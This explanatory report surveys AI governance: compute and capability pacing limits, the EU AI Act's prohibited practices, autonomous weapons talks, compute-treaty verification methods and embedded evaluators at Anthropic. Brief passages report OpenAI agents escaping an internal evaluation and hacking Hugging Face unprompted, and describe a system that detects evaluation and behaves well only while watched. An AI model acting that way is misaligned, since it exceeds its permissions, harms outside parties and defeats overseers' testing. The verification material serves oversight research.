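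The scale also needs constant maintenance because models keep outgrowing the benchmarks. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that the practical maximum on MMLU is about 93%, because some 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Epoch AI must keep adding harder tests. It has also changed its statistical method to give better-justified estimates of uncertainty, as Barry explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Such changes improve the research, but they can move a model across a legal threshold even if the model hasn't changed. A law would have to adopt one fixed version of the scale, which would then go out of date.

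Anthropic's index draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, according to a second reference note, *Epoch AI*. Companies can keep private tests out of the training data more easily than public ones, but a regulator couldn't enforce a limit on a score that only the company can calculate.

### Limiting the effort that goes into capabilities

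A regulator could limit the work that improves models instead of measuring how fast they improve. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They set three requirements for defining this work. First, substantially cutting the compute used for it should substantially slow progress. Second, this should hold even if companies rearrange or rename their work to escape the limit. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

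A rule that counted everything an AI company does would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield still prefer to exempt narrow safety work, narrow product development and service to outside users. These exemptions would let companies spend their remaining compute on safety, and outside access spreads both the power of the models and knowledge of what they can do. If the exemptions for safety work and products proved too hard to police, the rule could drop one or both.

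Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, show what such a limit might do to a company's budget. Their figures are illustrative:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that doesn't advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
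| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

The first row covers experiments on algorithms and data, the production and filtering of training data, training itself, and any use of AI models to help with these. It also covers safety research that makes models more capable, and customer conversations that the company later trains on. An engineer's coding agent counts when it works on training software but not when it works on the billing system, so the company has to log what each job was for.

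In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield would rather count a harmless activity than miss a useful one, because counting too much takes away some of the company's flexibility, while missing a useful activity lets the company move more and more research into an uncounted category. They also accept that activities needing little compute can go uncounted. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, is based on the worry that a few people with ordinary computers could find an important idea. Both could be right if small groups have the ideas but only large experiments show which ones work.

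A limit on the share of compute used for capabilities research allows more research as total compute grows. If a company cut that share from 66% to 20% while its total compute grew 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Kumar and Manning assume for the industry, it would be back to its original amount of research in about ten months. That would still be less than a third of the research it would have done without the cut. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a version of the same proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway self-improvement, by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover and would use the time to negotiate something more durable.

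Measurement error matters more as the cap gets tighter. Dean and Larsen think that thorough auditing could limit errors to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reports using its allowed 15% might really be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap. They don't think their basic method is robust enough without the extra auditing, and one of the loopholes that worries them most is research on computers outside the company.

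### How the AI Futures Project ranks the options

The AI Futures Project has proposed or assessed most of these limits. It puts verified reports on compute use first, followed by the shift of compute away from capabilities research. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any restriction on research needs these reports, even a waiting period that doesn't mention compute, because a company could otherwise follow the rule on the chips it reports and break it on others.

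Larsen and colleagues consider a simple perplexity limit, under which no company trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months, and judge it good but less good than other proposals. Their objections are gaming, the gap after pretraining, and overhang, their term for progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. Researchers could keep finding better pretraining methods without applying them to a large model. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, six months of unused discoveries would make the next run equivalent to one with almost 2.5 times as much compute. Rivals could also steal the discoveries in the meantime.

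Other limits also let the potential for rapid progress build up. A company that has moved its chips to serving customers can move them back, and a waiting period leaves a strong model ready for use. Larsen and colleagues reply that a delay is still worthwhile unless the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does good, and that governments may lift a limit gradually or never. They would support a perplexity limit much more strongly if it came with restrictions on new pretraining methods. Those restrictions would again require controlling ideas, a problem that MIRI's treaty draft also faces.

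They are less concerned about two of the weaknesses Pachocki names, the unknown floor and the missing link to specific dangers. Both make it hard to decide when a slowdown should begin, but they think it is already time for one. Someone who doubts that would give both weaknesses more weight and would probably prefer limits tied to particular abilities.

### Who sets the pace

Companies have proposed several of these limits for themselves, and one objection is that they shouldn't decide how fast they go. Amodei agrees, at least in principle. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves.

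Anthropic's conduct supports the warning. It adopted a waiting period less than a quarter as long as the shortest one its chief executive recommends, and Parekh notes that Amodei describes the voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The doubling in speed that METR found at Anthropic came despite Amodei's calls for a slowdown, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Delaying pretraining is still a real disadvantage when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and shareholders may not tolerate it for long if rivals don't delay too.

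The companies also choose how their progress is measured. OpenAI chose the text for its loss curve, and Anthropic chose the benchmarks for its index. Larsen and colleagues would support a perplexity limit only if a reasonable third party judged compliance, and Pachocki's post doesn't name one. Amodei's second essay goes further by proposing that government testers or licensed outsiders have the power to block both releases and internal training. An agreement among the companies alone could also run into legal trouble. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

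## Banning particular uses and practices

A ban on a use applies to anyone who uses AI in the forbidden way, whereas limits on pace apply to a few companies at the frontier. The best-known list of such bans is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the Act as the first law anywhere to impose such bans, and stresses that it prohibits practices rather than technologies.

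The eight prohibitions in the original article, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, took effect on February 2, 2025. The Digital Omnibus amendment added the last two prohibitions in the table, which have applied since December 2, 2026.

| Forbidden practice | Main conditions and exceptions | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | must distort behavior and cause significant harm, or be likely to | aim or effect |
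| Exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation | same | aim or effect |
| Social scoring | must lead to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context | effect |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | only if based solely on profiling or personality | purpose |
| Collecting faces for recognition databases | only untargeted scraping from the internet or security cameras | purpose |
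| Inferring emotions | only at work and in education; medical and safety uses exempt | setting |
| Inferring race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality from biometric data | labeling and filtering of lawfully acquired data exempt | purpose |
| Live biometric identification of people at a distance | only for law enforcement in public places; three exceptions | setting and purpose |
| Nude or sexual images of real people without their consent | only realistic images of identifiable people | purpose or foreseeable result |
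| Child sexual abuse material | lawful police work and safety testing exempt | purpose or foreseeable result |

Most of the bans cover both providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their work. The ban on live identification covers only use, so a company can still sell the equipment. The Act doesn't apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defense or national security purposes, to research and testing before release, or to people who use AI for purely personal reasons. Open-source systems aren't exempt from Article 5.

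### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks one of the EU AI Act's prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). That is more than twice the maximum fine for breaching the Act's duties on large models.

The national market surveillance authorities that enforce product safety rules also enforce most of the bans, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. Some countries divide the work further. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that under a bill Ireland published in February 2026, the central bank would enforce the bans in the financial services it regulates, and a workplace commission would enforce them in employment. The media regulator and the data protection commission would each enforce some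 of the remaining bans.

The Digital Omnibus, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives some cases to the Commission's AI Office instead. With some exceptions, the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. It also supervises AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network X, seems to fall into both categories.

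The original bans became enforceable in August 2025, but early in 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. The AI Office began enforcing the Act only on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission and British and Irish regulators have opened formal investigations into sexualized AI images, including those generated by Grok, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. Those investigations began before the ban on such images applied, so they must have started under other rules. Accounts of the 2026 changes mention no fine or other decision under Article 5, although a small national case could easily go unnoticed among so many authorities.

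### Manipulation

The European Commission's guidelines set out several conditions for Article 5's ban on manipulation, and a practice is prohibited under that ban only if it meets all of them. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

For the ban to apply, the system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Flashing an image too briefly for viewers to notice is subliminal, tailoring messages to someone's psychological weak points is manipulative, and imitating a relative's voice to scam somebody is deceptive. The ban can apply even when nobody intended this, such as when a system learns manipulative behavior from its training data or from people rewarding that behavior during training.

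The technique must also materially distort behavior, meaning it substantially reduces people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to do something they otherwise wouldn't. This test resembles one in EU consumer law. An authority would normally consider the average member of the group the system targets, but it can look at a single person if the system tailors its messages to individuals. The authority needs to show only that the technique can change behavior, not that it has done so.

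Finally, the distorted behavior must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on its severity, scale and duration, and on how vulnerable the victims are. Bruises, for example, normally don't count as significant harm.

The guidelines give the example of a wellness chatbot that pushes users into dangerous habits, such as strenuous exercise without rest or water. The chatbot would violate the ban if some users were likely to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack, and the provider had taken no suitable precautions. The provider's intention to improve people's health wouldn't matter. By contrast, a chatbot that occasionally makes up facts is probably legal if its provider warns users, builds in safeguards and doesn't intend it for sensitive work such as health care.

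Companion apps are harder to judge. The European Commission lists an app that makes its users emotionally dependent as a possible source of significant harm, including suicidal behavior. Suppose users of such an app talk to it for four hours a day and see less of their friends, but none of them hurts themselves. The provider could argue that its customers knowingly pay for warmth. An authority would have to show that the app impaired users' choice and that their isolation amounted to significant harm. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that psychological harm can build up slowly and is difficult to measure. It also says that all the prohibitions should be read narrowly because the fines are so high, which would help the provider in a close case.

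### Live face recognition

"Real-time remote biometric identification" usually means comparing faces on camera with a database while the people are still in view. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, warns that errors may affect people of some ages, sexes and ethnic groups more than others, and that a live match takes effect so quickly that there is little chance to check it.

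Article 5 bans the practice if it happens live, in a publicly accessible place and for law enforcement. It makes exceptions for three purposes:

- finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in serious crimes that the Act lists, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

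Even for one of these purposes, the police may use the system only if their country has passed a law that permits the exception. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database, and get approval for each use from a judge or an independent authority. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for.

Scanning the crowd in a railway station for known pickpockets is illegal because pickpocketing isn't on the list of crimes. The Act doesn't apply if an intelligence agency scans the same crowd purely for national security. The European Commission notes that this holds even if a private company does the work for the agency.

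A terrorism warning could raise a less clear case. Suppose the police learn that extremists may attack a Christmas market somewhere in the country, and they want to use cameras to compare every visitor at the largest market with photographs of 400 suspects. The exception covers a "genuine and foreseeable" threat of terrorism, which could include a threat where the police don't know which city is the target. But a court would have to decide whether 400 people can each be specific targets, or whether a list that long makes the search general surveillance.

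### What each kind of ban invites

Companies can try to evade a ban that depends on a product's purpose by relabeling the product. A company could sell software that guesses people's religion from their faces under the name "audience analytics". The Act partly addresses this by defining intended purpose to include advertisements, sales statements and technical documentation as well as the instructions. The company would have to keep the real purpose out of its brochures, which makes the product harder to sell. Relabeling doesn't protect the customer either, because according to the European Commission, the bans on use cover any misuse, including uses that the provider couldn't foresee or that its contract prohibited.

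Providers are less able to avoid a ban by relabelling a system when the ban depends on the system's effects, because the authority looks at what happens to people. Disputes are then about what caused the harm and how serious it is. A provider might blame a user's depression on other events in the user's life, and the guidelines accept that harm from outside factors doesn't count if the provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. The ban on manipulation also covers likely harm, so an authority can act before anyone is harmed, but it has to predict how people will respond.

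A ban that applies only in certain settings can push a function into another product or place. An employer may not use software to infer how its workers feel, but the ban doesn't seem to stop a call center from using it to measure how angry callers sound and judging staff by the results. The Act treats most systems that narrowly escape a ban, including emotion recognition, as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. But the Digital Omnibus delayed those duties, as Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* reports. For stand-alone systems, they will now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. Until then, a company that moves emotion recognition just outside the ban mainly has to tell the people exposed to it, under transparency rules that have applied since August 2026, and obey other laws, such as those on data protection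 and employment.

Exceptions also create loopholes. The ban on predicting crime covers predictions based *solely* on profiling or personality, so a police force might add one more fact, such as an old arrest, and argue that the ban no longer applies. The Act expressly exempts only systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime, and is less clear about systems that combine profiling with a little other evidence.

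A loophole in the rules on live face recognition lets the police begin without approval in an urgent case, as long as they request it within 24 hours. They could therefore scan the crowd at a football match and request approval after it ends. If the judge refuses, the police must stop and delete all the data and results, which removes much of the benefit of abusing the loophole but doesn't prevent the initial scanning.

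### The ban on nudification

The ban on nudification, the use of AI to undress people in pictures, followed worldwide outrage in 2026 over nude images that people had made with Grok. Apps built for nudification are easy to ban by their purpose, but a ban based only on purpose would have missed Grok, which is a general chatbot.

The European Union therefore wrote two tests for providers. A system is illegal if its intended purpose is to make the forbidden images. It is also illegal if it lacks adequate safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without significant technical modification. An app marketed as a swimsuit fitting tool could fail the second test if it generates nude images of strangers on request.

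Safeguards could include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and checking requests and finished images. Providers must also correct misuse they observe or people report. A developer whose model people download can't follow up on individual cases the way a company that runs its system through its own website can. The regulation allows for this by requiring what is reasonable given the method of release. It doesn't specify how much work counts as "significant technical modification", which will matter for downloadable models because people can retrain them to stop refusing.

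Users violate the ban only if they deliberately use a system to make such images. The ban doesn't cover cartoons. It also doesn't cover brightening an existing nude photograph, because this exposes nothing more. A private individual might invoke the Act's exemption for personal activity, but the European Commission maintains that a crime is never purely personal. Whether the ban applies to a teenager who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph may therefore depend on whether national law makes this a crime.

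In the European Parliament press release *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's negotiators, calls the result "an outright ban on AI nudification apps". This is accurate for apps made for that purpose, but for general image generators the rule works more like a safety duty with very large fines. The regulation says explicitly that it should not prevent providers from developing the ability to make images.

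EDRi, a digital rights group, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators added the new prohibitions in a great hurry. In comments published by the Council of the European Union (2026), Finland argued that adding prohibited practices would make the law less predictable. The 2025 guidelines don't cover the new bans, as Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out, so companies can't look there for examples of adequate safeguards. Predictability matters more to companies like xAI, whose products have many lawful uses, than to makers of dedicated nudification apps, which the bans clearly cover.

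### The case for regulating only use

One argument for leaving development free is that restrictions imposed early in development block an ability's good uses along with its bad ones. A court can instead examine what a particular user did and who suffered from it. Laws against fraud, stalking and discrimination already judge conduct this way, and they don't require anyone to forecast what an unfinished system will be able to do.

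Use bans also need revising less often than technical thresholds, which become outdated as training gets more efficient. The EU AI Act prohibits social scoring whether it is done with a simple statistical program or the newest model. Companies can't avoid the ban by training their models abroad, because the Act applies to foreign providers if they sell a system in the EU or if someone uses its output there. A compute ceiling in one country, by contrast, gives developers a reason to leave.

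The benefit to research may be the most persuasive argument for banning uses of AI rather than its development. The European Commission notes that developers may experiment before release with techniques that would count as manipulative in a consumer product. Scientists may also study how people respond to subliminal or deceptive AI. A rule against building manipulative systems could stop researchers who are trying to learn how to detect them.

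### Why a ban on use may come too late

The weakness of this approach is that it relies on deterring every person who has access to a dangerous system. Suppose that a million people can use a model that would enable any of them to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one tries that year is about 63%. If penalties deterred nine out of ten of those who would otherwise try, the chance would still be almost 10%. A 90% reduction would be a great success for nudification, because each image is a separate harm, but not for attacks that could kill thousands of people.

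In practice, the AI Act's bans on particular uses already affect how AI systems are designed, though only those that a provider releases or puts into service. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers shouldn't market a general-purpose system that is reasonably likely to behave or be used in a prohibited way, and they should build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse.

A use ban also does little to prevent harm that an AI system causes without anyone putting it to a prohibited use. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face after escaping from an internal evaluation, though nobody had asked them to attack it. Article 5 doesn't apply to research and testing before release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. It covers a city that tries out live face recognition on volunteers at a carnival, for example, but not an AI company that tests hacking agents on its own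 servers.

The guidelines do include cases where a system deceives people without anyone intending it. One example is a system that learns to detect when it is being evaluated, behaves well until the evaluation ends, and then resumes the bad behavior. The ban may cover such a system if significant harm is likely. But the deception happens during testing, when the Act usually doesn't apply, and it may lead the provider to release the system believing it is safe. The ban would then apply only after the best opportunity to stop the system had passed.

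Regulating only use therefore makes most sense when the harm affects one person at a time and a court can still stop the offender. For mass-casualty weapons and loss of control, unrestricted development is part of the risk, so anyone arguing for open research has to show that the research itself can't hurt outsiders.

### Autonomous weapons

The AI Act doesn't cover military systems, so limits on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves have to come from elsewhere. Governments have discussed these weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, but they haven't yet agreed on a rule.

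On November 21, 2026, after an all-night session in Geneva, countries at UN talks agreed only to start drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons. Their mandate is "to elaborate by consensus" a text that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that the talks will run until 2028. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presents the outcome as a beginning, while ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) emphasizes the lack of a firm commitment.

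About 100 countries wanted binding rules on killer robots, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pushed for a treaty within a year. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement, and Russia's objections were enough to weaken this one. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that the convention has produced no new law on weapons in 30 years.

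Autonomous weapons are also hard to define, because autonomy comes in degrees. One drone might lose radio contact and fly the last kilometer alone to a tank that its pilot chose as the target. Another might search an area for anything that looks like a tank, and a third might select what kind of vehicle to attack. A ban has to state how much of the decision a person must make, and when. The same drone might work in all three ways depending on its software settings, so a country could buy it for a permitted use and switch to a forbidden one during a war.

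Difficult wording can't explain the whole delay. The nudification ban also had to define consent, realism and adequate safeguards, yet it took effect in the same year as the outrage over Grok. EU governments had little reason to protect these apps, and none could veto the law alone, whereas in Geneva each country that would have to give up the most useful weapons had a veto.

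## What an outside inspector could check

Which restraints on AI outsiders can check depends on what they can observe. An inspector who took apart a military drone still couldn't tell which mode its owner would use in a war. Data centers pose a similar problem, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one.

| What outsiders observe | Restraints it could support | Restraints it couldn't support |
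|---|---|---|
| Chips and electricity | limits on data centers and cluster size | limits on abilities or uses |
| The work a cluster does | training ceilings that let old models keep running | capability red lines |
| Training records | compute thresholds, loss limits, waiting periods | limits on runs the developer left out of the records |
| A finished model's abilities | capability red lines, limits set by a reference model | limits that must apply before training |
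| Use in the world | bans on practices, duties to report incidents | limits on development |

A ban on superintelligence has no row of its own. Inspectors would have to enforce it through limits on compute, research or particular abilities.

### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding undeclared existing chips, and monitoring the declared ones. New chips are relatively easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. A register could record each chip's serial number and owner at the factory, and officials could update it whenever someone sold or moved the chip.

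No worldwide register exists yet. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has matched only 15% of the total to specific facilities. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so an intelligence agency could probably find more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips whose owners Epoch has not identified, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

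A data center's cooling equipment is its clearest sign from the air, but it becomes less distinctive as the site gets smaller. The table assumes that H100 chips run at 40% of peak speed.

| H100 chips | Power | What an outsider sees | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | large cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | chillers like those on hotels and hospitals | 1 month | 8 years |
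| 100 | 0.1 MW | a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 80 years |

The evidence for the 10-megawatt line is thin, since it comes from one study of a program that searched satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records don't help much at this size, because a steady 10-megawatt load could also come from a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a university. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors couldn't rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owner were deliberately hiding it, although a cluster near the upper end of that range would be hard to conceal.

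Small clusters are a serious problem only for compute ceilings as low as MIRI's. Scattered clusters are even harder to detect, because each site looks ordinary and inspectors have to discover that several are working together. More of these small sites will matter as training methods need less compute and less communication between sites.

### Telling training from inference

MIRI's draft treaty would restrict training but let companies keep running existing models. A company could switch the chips that serve its customers to training without buying or moving any. If inspectors couldn't tell the two uses apart, they would have to either shut down useful services or trust the operator.

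Training and inference use chips differently. Ansari reports that classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power use, network traffic and chip activity. Nobody was trying to disguise the work in those tests.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method for detecting AI training that an operator tries to disguise. Kimpson clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A statistical model fitted to the current during idling and inference flagged anything that didn't match. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. Among earlier detectors built from labeled examples of training, one caught only 43% of training disguised by a method absent from its examples.

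The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could probably ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once. But Kimpson tested only one chip, running a model with just 168 million parameters, so it's uncertain how well the method would work on a real cluster.

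The monitor also needs a recording that includes all of the permitted work and nothing else. If inspectors leave out a permitted activity, the monitor may raise alarms constantly, so they will notice the mistake. But if the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor may miss later training without any sign that something is wrong. Inspectors would therefore need to control the conditions of the recording as well as the sensor.

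Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. The model first writes many answers, which is inference, and the developer then uses the graded answers to adjust the model's parameters. A company can generate the answers on separate chips, where the work may look much like serving customers. An inspector also can't tell safety research from capabilities research by reading power use, so these readings would help little with Dean and Larsen's proposal to shift compute between the two.

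### Following one declared run

Suppose a company subject to MIRI's draft declares a training run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the 10^24 ceiling, and says the run used 2,000 H100s for 12 days.

An inspector would begin with the chip register, which should show who owns the 2,000 chips and where they are. At full speed, those chips could perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 12 days, twice the ceiling. At the usual 30 to 50% of peak, the total would be between 6 × 10^23 and slightly more than 10^24. The register therefore makes the company's figure plausible but can't show that the run was legal.

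A site inspection would establish whether the registered chips are there and whether other chips are connected to them. Inspectors could count the chips, compare serial numbers and install tamper-proof cameras, mostly with existing technology. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, and six also include challenge inspections, which let inspectors demand access to a site they suspect. But no international AI agreement yet gives anyone the right to enter such a site.

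Next, the inspector needs a record of what the chips did. Cloud companies already log the type of chip, the hours used and the network traffic, partly to bill their customers. Ansari rates these records as usable today, but they don't cover companies that run their own data centers, and they don't combine one customer's use across several providers. A company with its own chips could also write false logs.

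Hardware attestation would address false logs by having each chip produce a cryptographically signed record of its work. H100s already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and they wouldn't withstand a determined cheat. One proposal would add 10,000 small security circuits to each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would add at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

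The extra circuits would take up little space, but developing and deploying them would take years. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the feature, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips have it. If work started now, enough chips would have it between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A review that Ansari cites found no functional prototypes.

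The inspector could also re-run part of the training. The company would save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data used between them. The inspector would pick some intervals at random, repeat the declared work from the saved copy, and check whether the result matched the next copy. If the company divided the run into 1,000 intervals and falsified 50, re-running 60 random intervals would use 6% of the original compute and give the inspector about a 96% chance of selecting at least one false interval.

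Using partial re-running to verify a treaty is still a research proposal. Inspectors would have to allow for small numerical differences between runs without leaving room for cheating, and they would need secure access to the company's code and data. Some researchers hope to replace this access with cryptographic proofs that reveal less, but Ansari lists proof of training among the least mature mechanisms.

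Finally, the inspector compares the verified total with the limit and accounts for the rest of the chips' time. If the 12-day run took place in a 30-day month, the same chips had 18 days left, enough for another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% of peak. The inspector could not learn what the chips did on those days by re-running the declared work, and would need continuous monitoring or proof that the chips were switched off. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence at the point where a data center connects to the outside world, which could help inspectors test the operator's account later.

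### How ready the whole system is

The main verification plans combine these steps differently. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) uses six layers of checks, some on the chips, some around them and some relying on personnel, so a cheater has to defeat more than one check. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) relies on finding and inspecting facilities and includes no technical monitoring of what each chip does. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) adds checks on and around the chips and proof of training, but does not include re-running declared work.

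Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a strict enough regime could already control declared facilities, because inspectors who can't establish what the chips are doing could cut the power as a last resort. They set aside legal and commercial obstacles and don't estimate the regime's cost, though they expect it to rise as limits fall and more sites need monitoring.

Ansari is more pessimistic, finding that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. The two assessments are compatible because inspectors could enforce a shutdown with fairly simple tools, while reliably supervising thousands of permitted jobs requires tools that don't exist yet. A government that wants to keep the economic benefits of AI therefore needs better verification than one willing to turn the chips off.

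### Records, abilities and use

An auditor who sees a company's loss curve and experiment logs can check restraints that have little to do with the number of chips, such as a limit on loss or a promise not to use a new model for research during its first 14 days. The auditor needs those records to be complete, which is why Lifland wants verified reports on all of a company's compute.

Outsiders can test a finished model for dangerous abilities, though passing the tests doesn't prove that the model lacks them. Testing only the final version also comes late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff run the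 model.

Companies that provide AI online can monitor how people use it. In a study of controls on models in use, Ansari finds that 15 of 20 mechanisms already have a technical basis in commercial products. These mechanisms could support a ban on practices such as nudification, but reading individual requests invades users' privacy. The mechanisms are also little help when someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer.

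### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They can see partly trained models, ask employees how decisions were made and check whether safety rules are followed. Amodei promised embedded evaluators in September, and on October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving such access to a team from METR (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

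METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research shows what this access can achieve. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that the speedup was about twofold, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

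The public can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason in a race between companies, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgment.

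In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. This uncertainty would matter a great deal for a rule that takes effect at a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

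SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study but received free use of its models. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence of independence. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a section of an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence.

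METR can criticize the company, but it can't stop a training run or stay if the company withdraws its invitation. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority.

The arrangements are also new. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. That would pay for many more evaluators, but a firm with a large commercial partnership has reason to avoid offending the company it evaluates.

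Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards familiar from financial auditing. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with AI companies, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and answer to a body that could revoke their accreditation. Audit findings would also expire when the facts behind them changed, since a company can alter its models within days of an inspection.

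### Anthropic's September figures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* publishes three kinds of figures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The company wants embedded evaluators to monitor these figures. So far the figures are more useful as a baseline for later comparison than as proof of compliance with any limit.

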